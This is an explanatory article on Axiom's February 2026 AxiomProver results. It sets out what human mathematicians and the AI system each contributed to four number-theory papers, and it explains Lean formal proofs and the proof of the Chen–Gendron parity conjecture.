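# Who did what in Axiom's February 2026 mathematics results: AxiomProver and the human mathematicians

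## Axiom, AxiomProver and the four results

In February 2026 Axiom, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, posted four mathematics papers and credited the central proof in each to AxiomProver, an AI system it was building. AxiomProver takes a mathematical problem in ordinary language and tries to return a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The results are mostly in number theory. People picked the problems, wrote them up for the system and turned its output into papers. One of these people was Ken Ono, a prominent number theorist who had joined the company about two months earlier. The system's share of the work differs from paper to paper.

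### The company and Ken Ono

Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, founded Axiom in 2025 with Shubho Sengupta, a former AI researcher at Meta, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The papers list her as Letong Hong. That September the company announced $64 million in seed funding (VnExpress, *Building math AI startup*). The team list Axiom published in January 2026 had 21 names, five of them listed under mathematics.

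Ono is one of the five. He had taught Hong, and in December 2025 he announced on Facebook that he and his wife were "taking leave from UVA", the University of Virginia (Linh, 2026, *Legendary US mathematician Ken Ono*). His own web page still lists him as a Virginia professor, on leave. His title at Axiom is founding mathematician. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), he said that he does not write code, but writes internal papers for the engineers and explains to them how mathematicians work.

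He also owns shares in the company, which investors valued at $1.6 billion in March 2026. Physics Today first printed that he had no equity, then corrected the interview. The shares matter because nearly everything outsiders know about these four results comes from people with a position at Axiom. Only one author across the four papers, Dawei Chen of Boston College, lists an address outside Axiom. But Axiom posted the Lean files, which anyone can run.

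### AxiomProver in February 2026

AxiomProver first drew notice for its results on the December 2025 Putnam exam, a very hard mathematics contest for college students. It solved all 12 problems, 8 of them within the exam time, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). Axiom also said in that post that a technical report on the system would follow. The four February papers describe what AxiomProver was given and what it produced, but contain very little about how it works internally.

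For each run, meaning one attempt from start to finish, people gave AxiomProver a file with the problem in ordinary mathematical language and a one-line configuration file naming the version of Lean to use. Some runs also had a file with a one-line instruction. The system produced problem.lean, which holds the formal statement (the theorem as written in Lean), and solution.lean, which holds the formal proof. Axiom calls a run autonomous when nobody gives the system hints, corrections or extra lemmas (small auxiliary theorems) while it is working. Ono told Axios that some runs on open research problems took roughly 24 hours (*AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026).

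The system was at an early stage then, and Axiom has since taken on much larger projects. In October 2026 the company released a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce some 43 million lines of code. The February runs were far smaller, which makes it easier to see who did what.

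### What a proof in Lean is

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose, leaving out steps that readers can fill in, and other mathematicians read them and decide whether to believe them. A Lean proof leaves no gaps for the reader to fill. Ono and his colleague Jujian Zhang, in an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026), describe Lean as an interactive theorem prover and a functional programming language that rests on "dependent type theory". Every programming language with types can check that a program puts a number where a number should go. In Lean, a mathematical statement is itself a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type, so checking a proof is the same sort of task as checking that a program puts the right kind of value in the right place.

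Take the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even. In prose the proof is one line: if m = a + a and n = b + b, then m + n = (a + b) + (a + b). In Lean it can look like this:

```
theorem even_add_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the formal statement that, for natural numbers m and n, if m is even (an assumption named `hm`) and n is even, then m + n is even. The rest is the formal proof. `Even m` means, by definition, that some number added to itself gives m. The first `obtain` line uses the assumption about m to get a number a and the fact that m = a + a, and the next line does the same for n with a number b. The last line gives a + b as the number that, added to itself, equals m + n, and uses `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple equations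 and inequalities between whole numbers, for the remaining arithmetic.

Lean expands the whole proof into elementary steps and passes them to a small program, the kernel, which checks each one. The check is the same whether a person, a built-in procedure such as `omega` or an AI system produced that part of the proof, so nobody has to trust the source. When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem, exactly as the file states it, follows from the definitions it uses and Lean's basic axioms.

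The kernel checks a theorem exactly as the file states it. If the example mistakenly had `Even (m + m)` instead of `Even (m + n)`, the result would be a true theorem with an easy proof, and the kernel would accept it even though it is not the intended theorem. A formal statement is faithful if it matches the original problem. The kernel cannot test for this because it has no access to the original problem.

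The word `Even` in the example comes from Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians have written in Lean. A new proof can use anything in Mathlib without proving it again, but has to build whatever Mathlib lacks. After working on one of the four problems, Axiom wrote in *Proof of Concept* (2026) that the limit is usually the quality and breadth of this library, and rarely the AI itself. Axiom is describing its own product, but the papers give the claim some support, because the authors picked two of the four problems partly because they thought Mathlib already contained enough of the necessary mathematics.

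Formal proofs also get long. On a Putnam problem about counting the orderings of a list that rise and fall in a given pattern, Axiom's mathematicians and AxiomProver found the same natural idea, which a person can sketch in a couple of paragraphs. Axiom reported that the Lean version was 2,054 lines long and took AxiomProver 518 minutes. Hardly anyone would learn the mathematics from such a file, so someone still has to write a paper.

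### The four results

The first paper concerns k-differentials, which give a surface a flat geometry with cone-shaped points. Mathematicians classify them partly by spin parity, which is either odd or even. Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron had determined the spin parity for the two simplest kinds of surface, but their result assumed a simple rule for whether a certain count of pairs of whole numbers is odd or even. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that rule in *Parity of $k$-differentials in genus zero and one*.

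A numerical semigroup is the set of totals made by adding copies of a few fixed numbers with no common factor. The numbers 3 and 5, for example, give every total except 1, 2, 4 and 7. Leonid Fel conjectured a formula that expresses certain algebraic quantities attached to any such set in terms of the missing totals and the fixed numbers. Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) proved it in *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups*.

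A whole number is square-free if no perfect square larger than 1 divides it. A "dead end" is a square-free number that stops being square-free whichever digit one writes after it. In *Dead ends in square-free digit walks*, Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) calculated that about 1.3 in every billion whole numbers are dead ends, and gave a formula that covers every number base.

The last result goes back to Ernst Kummer's nineteenth-century work on Fermat's Last Theorem, which succeeded for "regular" primes: those primes p that divide none of the numerators in a list of fractions, the Bernoulli numbers B₂, B₄ and so on up to Bₚ₋₃. For almost all primes, Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026), in *Almost all primes are partially regular*, proved that p passes this test on the first stretch of the list, up to an index somewhat below the square root of p. ("Almost all" means that the exceptions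 make up a share of the primes that shrinks towards zero as one counts further.)

### The headlines and the papers

The press gave a simpler account. According to Dohler's summary, *AI Math Startup Cracks Four Long-Standing Unsolved Mathematical Problems*, WIRED reported on 4 February 2026 that Axiom's AI had solved four previously unsolved problems. Five days later, eWeek published Harvey's *Axiom.AI Just Solved a Math Problem No Human Could Crack* (2026), which covered only Fel's conjecture.

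Fel's conjecture comes closest to fitting that description. Someone outside Axiom had posed it, it was open, and the formal proof covers all of it. But "long-standing" is a stretch, since both Fel's conjecture and the one by Chen and Gendron appeared in papers from 2022. Nobody had shown that "no human could crack" Fel's conjecture, either.

The other three results fit less well. AxiomProver found the step that people had missed in the Chen–Gendron conjecture, but the Lean proof covers only one lemma of the argument, and the rest is in ordinary prose. A mathematician named Mirsky had already obtained the dead-ends result in 1947, as the authors learned after posting, so that problem was not open. Chen and colleagues believe the theorem on primes is new, but they raised the question themselves and call the methods standard for experts in the field. None of this makes the proofs wrong, but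 it does make "AI solved four open problems" a poor summary. The papers contain most of the information needed for a better one.

### Five stages of the work

A better summary has to split the work up. Each of the four results went through five stages:

1. Choosing the problem. Someone decides that a question is worth asking, and that the system has some chance with it.
2. Writing the statement, first in ordinary language with all the definitions it needs, and then in Lean.
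3. Finding the proof, which includes both the main idea and the long chain of small steps that carries it out.
4. Checking the proof, and checking that it proves the right thing.
5. Writing the paper, with the background, the motivation and an argument that a person can follow.

Axiom usually divides the work roughly as Axios describes: researchers give AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language, the system translates it into Lean and develops a proof, a separate checker verifies every step, and mathematicians then write the article. In an appendix to the April paper *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026), Axiom says that AxiomProver was asked to translate the statements it received into Lean and prove them. It was not asked to choose the main theorems or decide how to organize the paper.

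Two of the stages involve both people and software. In the February runs, people wrote the statement in ordinary language and AxiomProver wrote the Lean version, so either step could introduce an error. During checking, the Lean kernel can verify the formal proof, but a person still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem and read any part of the argument that was not formalized. For the Chen–Gendron conjecture, that part includes the whole passage connecting the formalized lemma to the odd-or-even rule.

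## Who chose the problems and wrote the statements

People chose all four problems. Dawei Chen brought his own conjecture to Ono, and people at Axiom picked the other three. They wanted problems on which AxiomProver had a fair chance. That makes sense for an early test, but it means these successes don't show how the system would do on a problem picked for its importance alone.

### How Axiom picked

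Axiom explained its choice most fully for Fel's conjecture, giving five reasons. The conjecture was open, and settling it would take substantial algebra rather than one clever line. It looked feasible to formalize with Mathlib as it then stood. It connected additive number theory and commutative algebra. It was rigid enough that a clean formula ought to exist. It was also timely, because the polynomials in Fel's formula had recently turned up in connection with Ramanujan's Lost Notebook, a set of notes from about 1920.

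The second reason probably ruled out the most candidates. In the Fel paper, Chen and colleagues write that they "didn't want to worry about gaps in Mathlib preventing the formalization". They expected a proof would not need a full Lean treatment of numerical semigroups and the related algebra. The only reason Chen and colleagues give for choosing the dead-ends problem is that it was within reach of Mathlib. The theorem on primes had a slightly different purpose, which was to test whether the system could prove an estimate in analytic number theory (the branch that uses calculus to count primes and similar things) when given only the statement.

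Neither the Fel paper nor the dead-ends paper reports how many other problems Axiom considered or how many AxiomProver failed on, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from the four successes.

Ono had written a paper on these polynomials with Fel and Tewodros Amdeberhan, which appeared in the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A* in 2026. They showed that the polynomials match certain functions built from Ramanujan's series, and used this to prove two of Fel's other conjectures about them, but left the conjecture on numerical semigroups open. Ono's work therefore accounts for part of the "renewed relevance" that Axiom mentions. Axiom does not say who proposed the problem, but Ono seems the most likely person, and he was well placed to judge that a proof might be near. Chen and colleagues also thank Fel and Amdeberhan for discussions, without saying when these took place.

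All of this is normal, since mathematicians mostly work on problems close to what they already know. But choosing a problem that is open, worth solving and probably solvable takes expertise, and here the human mathematicians supplied all of it.

### Which of the four were open

Two of the four problems had already been published as conjectures, one by Chen and Gendron and the other by Fel. Fel had calculated the first four cases of his formula directly, noticed that the same polynomials kept appearing, and guessed the general pattern. His guess was an open problem in the usual sense, a precise claim that anyone could have tried to prove.

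The dead-ends question goes back to a 2020 preprint that grew out of a summer research group. In it, Miller, Peng and colleagues asked whether one can start from a square-free number and append digits forever so that every number along the way is square-free. Starting from 2 and always appending the smallest digit that works gives 2, 21, 210, 2101, 21010 and so on. In the published version, *Walking to infinity along some number theory sequences* (2024), they conjectured that such an infinite sequence exists.

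They based this on a random model. About 61% of whole numbers are square-free (the exact share is $6/\pi^2$), so they treated each new number as square-free with that probability, independently of the others. In this model, the chance that all ten digits fail at a given step is $(1-6/\pi^2)^{10}$, or about 8.6 in 100,000, and an infinite walk exists from almost any starting point. They also noted that some square-free numbers get stuck, such as 231546210170694222. Appending any digit to it gives a number divisible by the square of one of the first eight primes.

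Chen and colleagues named such numbers dead ends and asked how common they are, a question Miller and colleagues had not asked. They multiplied the model's 8.6 in 100,000 by the share of numbers that are square-free, and presented the product, about 5.2 in 100,000, as Miller and colleagues' prediction for the density of dead ends. The true density is about 40,000 times smaller. The comparison is a little unfair, because Miller and colleagues had calculated the model's figure only as a first step towards their estimate for infinite walks, and had warned that the independence assumption was a weakness of such models.

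The result does not settle their conjecture either. A walk that has not reached a dead end can still fail later if every way of continuing it eventually reaches one. The rarity of dead ends makes an infinite walk more plausible but does not prove that one exists. Chen and colleagues described the conjecture as open in February 2026, and it still appears to be open. In October, Mosahab, Boyyakar and colleagues reviewed the earlier work on such walks in *On digit-appending walks along linear recurrences* (2026) and mentioned no proof. Miller is a co-author of that paper, as is Scott Kominers of Harvard, who had studied the same kind of walk along the Fibonacci numbers.

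The theorem on primes was not a known problem, and its authors call it new only "to the best of our knowledge". Axiom Math was less careful in *Primes*, its blog post about the result, which calls it "an open problem" and has "A 350-year-old question" under the title. The old question is Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor settled in the 1990s.

The new theorem is related to a famous open problem, the Kummer–Vandiver conjecture. The conjecture concerns the class group, which measures how badly unique factorization into primes fails in the number system formed by adding the $p$-th roots of unity. This group splits into odd and even pieces, and the conjecture is that the relevant even pieces are trivial for every odd prime $p$. The theorem implies this for almost all primes, but only for the first few pieces. For a prime near one million, it stops before piece number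 270, while the full list runs to nearly a million. The theorem is therefore a partial result towards the conjecture, and people at Axiom decided which part to attempt.

### Mirsky's note of 1947

Kannan Soundararajan, a number theorist at Stanford, told Axiom about Leon Mirsky's earlier result. Mirsky's five-page paper, "Note on an asymptotic formula connected with r-free integers", appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Mathematics*. An r-free integer is not divisible by any $r$-th power larger than 1, so the square-free numbers are the case $r=2$. The title doesn't mention digits or walks, so a search for those words would probably miss the paper.

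Chen and colleagues started from the article by Miller and colleagues, whose twelve references do not include Mirsky. Miller and colleagues had not raised the density question, so they had no reason to look for an answer to it. Chen and colleagues thank Miller and Kominers for comments on an earlier version, but they learned of Mirsky's work from Soundararajan.

Axiom made the correction publicly. Chen and colleagues added a note about Mirsky to the description of the posted Lean files and added his article to the paper's reference list. Miller, Kominers and their co-authors have since described Mirsky's work as "seemingly-forgotten" (Mosahab and colleagues put this in a footnote).

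The Lean proof is still valid, because the kernel checks whether a theorem follows, not who proved it first. Humans made the mistake when choosing the problem. But the mistake weakens Chen and colleagues' claim that AxiomProver, given the question without the answer, "correctly discovered" the formula. The result had been in print for 79 years by then, so AxiomProver's training data may have included Mirsky's formula or something close to it. AxiomProver may equally have derived the formula afresh, because doing so takes only standard tools from elementary number theory. The input and output files don't show which happened.

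No similar correction seems to have appeared for the theorem on primes. In early December 2026, Axiom Math's post did not mention an earlier result, and it had a link labelled "Journal", which suggests that the paper has been published. In a later version of the posted files, Chen and colleagues record a move from Lean 4.26.0 to 4.34.0-rc2, which does not affect whether the theorem is new. The lack of a correction is only modest evidence that it is new. Nobody had connected the dead-ends result with Mirsky until the right person read it, and a theorem that experts can prove by standard methods could well appear in an older paper under another name.

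### What AxiomProver received

For Fel's conjecture, the result on dead ends and the theorem on primes, people wrote the problem in LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use for their papers.

| Result | Problem file | Task file | Version file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fel's conjecture | Fel_Conjecture.tex | "1. State and prove Fel's conjecture in Lean." | lean-4.26.0 |
| Dead ends | dead-ends.tex | "Read dead-ends.tex." | lean-4.26.0 |
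| Theorem on primes | problem.tex | none | lean-4.26.0 |

The task and version files contain no mathematical help. Anything people told AxiomProver about a problem was in the LaTeX file, and the three LaTeX files contain different amounts of help.

For Fel's conjecture, people supplied the complete formula and the definitions it uses, and AxiomProver had to prove it. For the theorem on primes, they supplied the complete bound. Only the dead-ends file left the answer blank. The task was to find, for each number base $b$, a constant such that the count of dead ends up to $X$ equals that constant times $X$, plus an error that becomes negligible compared with $X$. AxiomProver had to find both a formula for the constant and a proof, and Chen and colleagues note that the formula in problem.lean is the system's own.

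Even there, people gave the solver a hint, though a small one, since a number theorist would expect what it implied. By asking for the constant, they implied that it exists, and so that dead ends have a definite density in every base rather than a proportion that never converges.

### How much the definitions already did

People did very little of the mathematical work when they set up the dead-ends problem. The definition needs only square-free numbers and digits, and anyone can check an example by hand. In base 2, the number 22 is a dead end because appending a 0 gives 44, which is divisible by 4, and appending a 1 gives 45, which is divisible by 9. About one whole number in 24 is a dead end in base 2. The people who chose the question made it manageable by asking about a single step, where the ten possible digits in base 10 lead to ten conditions on one number, and not about the infinite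 walk, which involves infinitely many conditions.

In the theorem on primes, more of the work is in the statement. AxiomProver had to show that, for any $\alpha > 1/2$, the number of primes up to $X$ that fail the test is at most

$$C_\alpha\,\frac{X}{(\log X)^{2\alpha}},$$

where $C_\alpha$ is a constant that may depend on $\alpha$. For a prime $p$, the test covers the Bernoulli numbers with index up to $\sqrt{p}/(\log p)^{\alpha}$. There are roughly $X/\log X$ primes up to $X$. The bound therefore makes the failures a vanishing share of the primes exactly when $2\alpha$ is larger than 1, which is the condition $\alpha > 1/2$. Whoever wrote this had already worked out how far along the list one can go before the estimate stops being useful. It is hard to see how they could have done so without at least a rough idea of the proof.

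People had also put the problem in an easier form. The theorem matters to number theorists because of the class group, but the problem was stated in terms of Bernoulli numbers, which are ordinary fractions that can be defined in a line or two. Deep theorems by Jacques Herbrand, Ken Ribet and Heinrich-Wolfgang Leopoldt connect the two. Axiom Math did not ask the system to prove any of these theorems. The human authors cited them in the paper and drew the consequences for the class group themselves.

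The definitions did the most for Fel's conjecture. For a numerical semigroup $S$, the conjecture is that for every whole number $p \ge 0$ (here $p$ need not be prime)

$$K_p(S)=\sum_{r=0}^{p}\binom{p}{r}\,G_r(S)\,T_{p-r}(\sigma)+\frac{2^{p+1}\,T_{p+1}(\delta)}{p+1}.$$

On the right-hand side, $G_r(S)$ is the sum of the $r$-th powers of the gaps, the whole numbers missing from $S$. The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the sums $\sigma_k$ of the $k$-th powers of the generators, and $\delta$ for the numbers $\delta_k = (\sigma_k-1)/2^k$. The $T_n$ are Fel's polynomials.

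The left-hand side is harder. $K_p(S)$ comes from the syzygies (roughly, relations among relations) of a ring attached to $S$. Algebraists usually study syzygies through a construction called a minimal free resolution, and Axiom hoped to avoid building that theory in Lean.

As a shortcut, Chen and colleagues take the infinite series with one term $z^s$ for every $s$ in $S$ and multiply it by $1-z^d$ for each generator $d$. The result is a polynomial called the Hilbert numerator, whose exponents and coefficients determine $K_p(S)$ without a resolution. For the generators 3 and 5, the polynomial is $1-z^{15}$, and the only exponent that counts is 15. Squaring it and dividing by twice the product of the generators gives $K_0 = 225/30 = 7.5$. Fel's formula gives the same value by adding the 4 gaps to $(3+5-1)/2 = 3.5$. Chen and colleagues call this definition "somewhat ad hoc", but it is enough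 for the conjecture.

They also changed the definition of the polynomials. Fel defined $T_n$ through long alternating sums of powers, with one term for each way of choosing some of the generators. Chen and colleagues define it as $n!$ times the coefficient of $t^n$ in the product of the factors $(e^{dt}-1)/(dt)$, one for each generator $d$. It takes only a few lines to check that the two definitions agree, but the second already has the form their written proof needs.

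People wrote the paper after the run, so its definitions alone do not show what AxiomProver was given. Axiom listed what the input covered: numerical semigroups, gap sets, the Hilbert numerator, $K_p(S)$ and the defining properties of the $T_n$. Free resolutions are not on the list. People seem to have removed most of the commutative algebra before the run, leaving AxiomProver to prove an identity about polynomials and power series.

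## The Chen–Gendron conjecture: the system's idea and the part that was formalized

AxiomProver found the missing step for the Chen–Gendron conjecture and, in a separate task, wrote the Lean proof of one lemma. Press accounts treated the two tasks as one.

### How the problem reached Axiom

The conjecture was a by-product of work on $k$-differentials by two geometers, Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron. In their long paper *Towards a classification of connected components of the strata of k-differentials* (2021), they called it "an amusing conjecture in number theory", checked it for odd $k$ up to 21, and marked three theorems as conditional on it. Chen also discussed it with another mathematician, Dubi Kelmer.

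Dawei Chen later tried and failed to get a proof from ChatGPT, according to WIRED's article of 4 February 2026. In January 2026 he told Ono about the problem at the Joint Mathematics Meetings, a large annual conference in the United States. According to WIRED, Ono had a proof for him the next morning. Chen and colleagues confirm the meeting in their acknowledgements, but not the overnight timing.

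The failure with ChatGPT is weak evidence that AxiomProver could do something other AI systems of the time could not. It was one person's attempt with a general-purpose chatbot, and there is no public record of what he asked.

### k-differentials and spin parity

A k-differential on a surface is an object that looks like $f(z)\,(dz)^k$ near each point, where $f$ may have zeros and poles. The orders of the zeros and poles determine the angles of the cone points in the flat geometry. Geometers collect all the k-differentials with given orders into one space and ask how many separate pieces it has. Spin parity, an odd-or-even label that stays the same under gradual deformation, helps to tell the pieces apart, because two differentials with different labels must lie in different pieces. For $k=1$, when all the orders are even, the label is the parity of the dimension of a certain space of functions.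 For larger $k$, geometers use a $k$-sheeted covering surface, where the k-differential becomes the $k$-th power of an ordinary differential, and take the label of that ordinary differential.

Even values of $k$ are fairly easy to handle because mathematicians already had explicit formulas for them. Odd values are harder, even on a sphere, because the covering surface is usually not a sphere. For example, if the k-differential has three zeros or poles, and none of their orders shares a factor with $k$, the covering surface has $(k-1)/2$ handles, which is ten for $k=21$.

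For this three-point case, Chen and Gendron showed that the dimension they needed equals the number of triples of whole numbers satisfying a certain relation, and then rewrote the triples as pairs. They handled spheres with more special points by induction, splitting one zero into two at each step, and handled composite $k$ by working through its prime factors. They reduced the torus (the surface with one handle) to the sphere, so all these cases depended on the count of pairs.

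### The conjecture

Let $k$ be an odd number, at least 3, and write $m=(k-1)/2$. For a whole number $n$, let $N_k(n)$ be the number of pairs $(b_1,b_2)$, with both entries between 1 and $m$, such that

$$b_1+b_2\ge m+1 \quad\text{and}\quad b_2\equiv n\,b_1 \pmod k.$$

The second condition means that $b_2$ and $nb_1$ leave the same remainder when divided by $k$. The conjecture is that if $k$ shares no factor with $n$ or with $n+1$, then

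$$N_k(n)\equiv\left\lfloor\frac{k+1}{4}\right\rfloor \pmod 2,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. In words, the two sides are both odd or both even.

Strangely, $n$ does not appear on the right side of this formula, even though the count depends on $n$. In the table that Chen and Gendron compiled, the counts for $k=19$ are all odd (1, 3 and 5), and those for $k=17$ are all even (2 and 4).

They could prove the case $n=1$ by hand because the pairs then have the form $(b,b)$, and $N_k(1)$ is the number of integers from $(k+1)/4$ to $(k-1)/2$. They noticed that swapping $b_1$ and $b_2$ replaces $n$ by its inverse modulo $k$ without changing the count, which roughly halved the number of cases to check. Neither observation helps much with a general $n$.

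### The proof

The proof has two parts. Lemma 2.5 writes $N_k(n)$ as the difference of two sums, and Lemma 2.4 determines whether each sum is odd or even. The sums are

$$F_k(a)=\left\lfloor\frac{a+m}{k}\right\rfloor+\left\lfloor\frac{2a+m}{k}\right\rfloor+\dots+\left\lfloor\frac{ma+m}{k}\right\rfloor.$$

Since $m$ is just under half of $k$, adding $m$ before rounding down rounds $ai/k$ to the nearest whole number. So $F_k(a)$ is the sum of the fractions $a/k, 2a/k,\dots,ma/k$, each rounded to the nearest whole number.

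**Lemma 2.5.** $N_k(n)=F_k(n+1)-F_k(n)$.

The proof compares the two sums term by term. For a fixed value $b$ of the pair's first entry, the $b$-th terms are $nb/k$ and $(n+1)b/k$, each rounded. The second fraction is larger by $b/k$, which is less than a half, so the rounded value either stays the same or goes up by 1.

Let $r$ be the remainder when $nb$ is divided by $k$. The rounded value goes up exactly when the first fraction is below a halfway mark and the second is above it, which means $r\le m$ and $r+b\ge m+1$. These are exactly the conditions for the pair $(b,r)$ to count towards $N_k(n)$, and no other pair starting with $b$ counts. Each $b$ therefore contributes the same amount to both sides, and adding over all $b$ gives the lemma.

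**Lemma 2.4.** Suppose $a$ is positive and shares no factor with $k$. If $a$ is odd, $F_k(a)$ is even. If $a$ is even, $F_k(a)$ has the same parity as $\lfloor (k+1)/4\rfloor$.

The proof needs Jacobi symbols here. For an odd prime $p$ that does not divide $a$, the Legendre symbol $\left(\frac{a}{p}\right)$ is $+1$ if some perfect square leaves the same remainder as $a$ when divided by $p$, and $-1$ otherwise. For example, perfect squares not divisible by 5 leave remainder 1 or 4 when divided by 5, so $\left(\frac{2}{5}\right)=-1$. The Jacobi symbol $\left(\frac{a}{k}\right)$ extends this to any odd $k$ that shares no factor with $a$. It is the product of the Legendre symbols for the prime factors of $k$, counting repeated factors, so $\left(\frac{2}{15}\right)=\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)\left(\frac{2}{5}\right)=(-1)(-1)=1$.

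Nineteenth-century mathematicians found two ways to calculate this symbol without factoring $k$. Both use the multiples $a,2a,\dots,ma$:

- The Gauss–Schering lemma counts how many of these multiples leave a remainder larger than $m$ on division by $k$. If the count is $M$, the symbol is $(-1)^M$.
- Eisenstein's lemma rounds the fractions $a/k,2a/k,\dots,ma/k$ down and adds them. If the total is $S$ and $a$ is odd, the symbol is $(-1)^S$.

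Rounding to the nearest whole number gives the same result as rounding down, plus 1 whenever the remainder is larger than $m$, so $F_k(a)=S+M$. When $a$ is odd, both lemmas apply to the same symbol, so $S$ and $M$ are both odd or both even, and their sum is even.

When $a$ is even, Eisenstein's lemma does not apply directly. But $a+k$ is odd, and it has the same Jacobi symbol as $a$ because the symbol depends only on the remainder modulo $k$. Replacing $a$ by $a+k$ raises the $i$-th rounded-down fraction by exactly $i$, so the total becomes

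$$S+(1+2+\dots+m)=S+\frac{k^2-1}{8}.$$

This new total has the same parity as $M$, so $F_k(a)=S+M$ has the same parity as $(k^2-1)/8$. Both $(k^2-1)/8$ and $\lfloor (k+1)/4\rfloor$ are even when $k$ leaves remainder 1 or 7 on division by 8, and odd when the remainder is 3 or 5.

The conjecture now follows. One of $n$ and $n+1$ is odd and the other is even, and neither shares a factor with $k$, so Lemma 2.4 applies to both. The sum for the odd number is even, so it doesn't affect the parity of the total, and the sum for the even number has the parity the conjecture requires.

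The smallest interesting example is $k=5$ and $n=1$, where $m=2$. The candidate pairs are $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, and only the second has a total of at least 3, so $N_5(1)=1$. For $F_5(2)$, the fractions are $2/5$ and $4/5$, which round to 0 and 1, so the sum is 1. For $F_5(1)$, the fractions are $1/5$ and $2/5$, both of which round to 0. The difference is $1-0=1$, as Lemma 2.5 requires, and $\lfloor 6/4\rfloor=1$ is odd too.

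There is a neater way to put the result. The standard formula for the Jacobi symbol of 2 is $\left(\frac{2}{k}\right)=(-1)^{(k^2-1)/8}$, so the conjecture amounts to

$$(-1)^{N_k(n)}=\left(\frac{2}{k}\right).$$

Chen and colleagues also used Jacobi symbols to shorten the geometric answer. For a $k$-differential on a sphere with odd $k$ and orders $2m_1,2m_2,\dots$, the spin parity is the parity of the number of orders for which $\left(\frac{2}{d_i}\right)$ differs from $\left(\frac{2}{k}\right)$, where $d_i$ is the greatest common divisor of $k$ and $m_i$. For $k=7$ these symbols are all $+1$, so the spin parity is always even. For $k=5$ and orders $-2,-2,-6$, every $d_i$ is 1 and all three orders count, so the spin parity is odd. The rule for the torus has one extra term, which depends on which piece of the space the differential lies in.

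### How much had people missed?

The full argument takes about three pages and uses only textbook facts. Part of the idea had been in print since 2021, when Chen and Gendron split the prime factors of $k$ into those that are $\pm1$ modulo 8 and those that are $\pm3$. They noted that $\lfloor (k+1)/4\rfloor$ is odd exactly when $k$ has an odd number of factors of the second kind, counted with repetition. This is the multiplication rule for $\left(\frac{2}{k}\right)$, though they did not call it that. They lacked a way to connect the count on the left-hand side to the same symbol.

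AxiomProver found that connection, and Chen and colleagues call the reduction "the key elusive step". A human could probably have found it too, since a specialist in quadratic residues who saw a count of remainders and a pattern modulo 8 might well have thought of Gauss's lemma. But the conjecture was in the appendix of a geometry paper of about 60 pages, and it is unclear how many number theorists had ever tried to prove it. The evidence indicates that AxiomProver found a short proof that the people who cared about the problem did not have.

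### The discovery phase and the Lean task

People used AxiomProver twice on this problem, and gave it different things each time.

| | Discovery phase | Lean task |
|---|---|---|
| What people supplied | The statement of the conjecture | Lemma 2.5 in ordinary language, and the version of Lean |
| What AxiomProver returned | The reformulation with Jacobi symbols and the reduction to sums of rounded fractions | problem.lean and solution.lean |
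| What Axiom posted | No input or output files | The input and output files |

Chen and colleagues write that AxiomProver received no reference to Chen and Gendron's paper, no geometry and no hint about methods in the discovery phase. If so, the system chose to use Jacobi symbols on its own. This is the most impressive thing in the paper, but outsiders cannot check it. The files that Chen and colleagues posted all belong to the Lean task, apart from a hand-written script that tests small cases. Dawei Chen does not work for Axiom and put his name to the account, which gives it some independent support, but he seems to have seen the finished proof and not the run that produced it.

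It is also unclear how complete the first output was. Chen and colleagues credit AxiomProver with the reformulation, the proof strategy and identifying the classical lemmas, but they say that the human authors wrote the paper without AI. For instance, the replacement of $a$ by $a+k$ in the even case of Lemma 2.4 could have been in the system's output, or a person could have added it while writing the paper. The origin of such a small step hardly matters, but nobody outside the project can tell which lines of the prose proof came from AxiomProver and which came from the people.

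Between the two phases, someone wrote up the identity in Lemma 2.5 as a problem and gave it back to AxiomProver, which stated and proved it in Lean without further help. This was a much easier job than the first, because the formula was already written down and its proof by hand takes a few paragraphs.

The Lean proof is also short. Its file, solution.lean, has 149 lines, according to *Lean 4.26.0 on FreeBSD 15.0-RELEASE*, a page on the personal site wal.sh. The page describes an outsider's attempt to rebuild the files a few days after Axiom posted them. The attempt failed at first because the right version of Lean would not run on the outsider's operating system, then succeeded on a rented Linux machine. Preparing Mathlib there took 15 to 20 minutes, and building the proof took about five seconds.

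The names of the auxiliary lemmas suggest that AxiomProver used much the same argument as the written proof. It turned each difference of rounded terms into a 0 or a 1, rewrote the count of pairs as a sum of such terms, and matched the two. The last step, which wal.sh's *AxiomProver* (2026) reproduces, is a single line that rewrites both sides of the identity until they agree.

### What the Lean proof leaves out

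Lemma 2.5 is an exact equation between whole numbers. It does not involve Jacobi symbols, or even the distinction between odd and even. So the Lean proof does not contain the idea for which AxiomProver deserves the most credit.

Lemma 2.4 depends on the Gauss–Schering lemma and Eisenstein's lemma, and someone would have had to formalize both before AxiomProver could use them. Chen and colleagues chose not to ask AxiomProver to do this because they wanted to test "the discovery of novel proofs, not library building". They did not formalize the geometry either, so the theorems on the sphere and the torus still depend on Chen and Gendron's long prose argument, whose missing assumption has now been proved.

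The decision was reasonable for an experiment, since both classical lemmas have been in the literature for more than a century. But it meant that the machine checked the part of the proof that is easiest to check by hand. Lemma 2.4 is not much harder, though, and the final formula agrees with the table Chen and Gendron made years earlier, so there is little reason to doubt the result.

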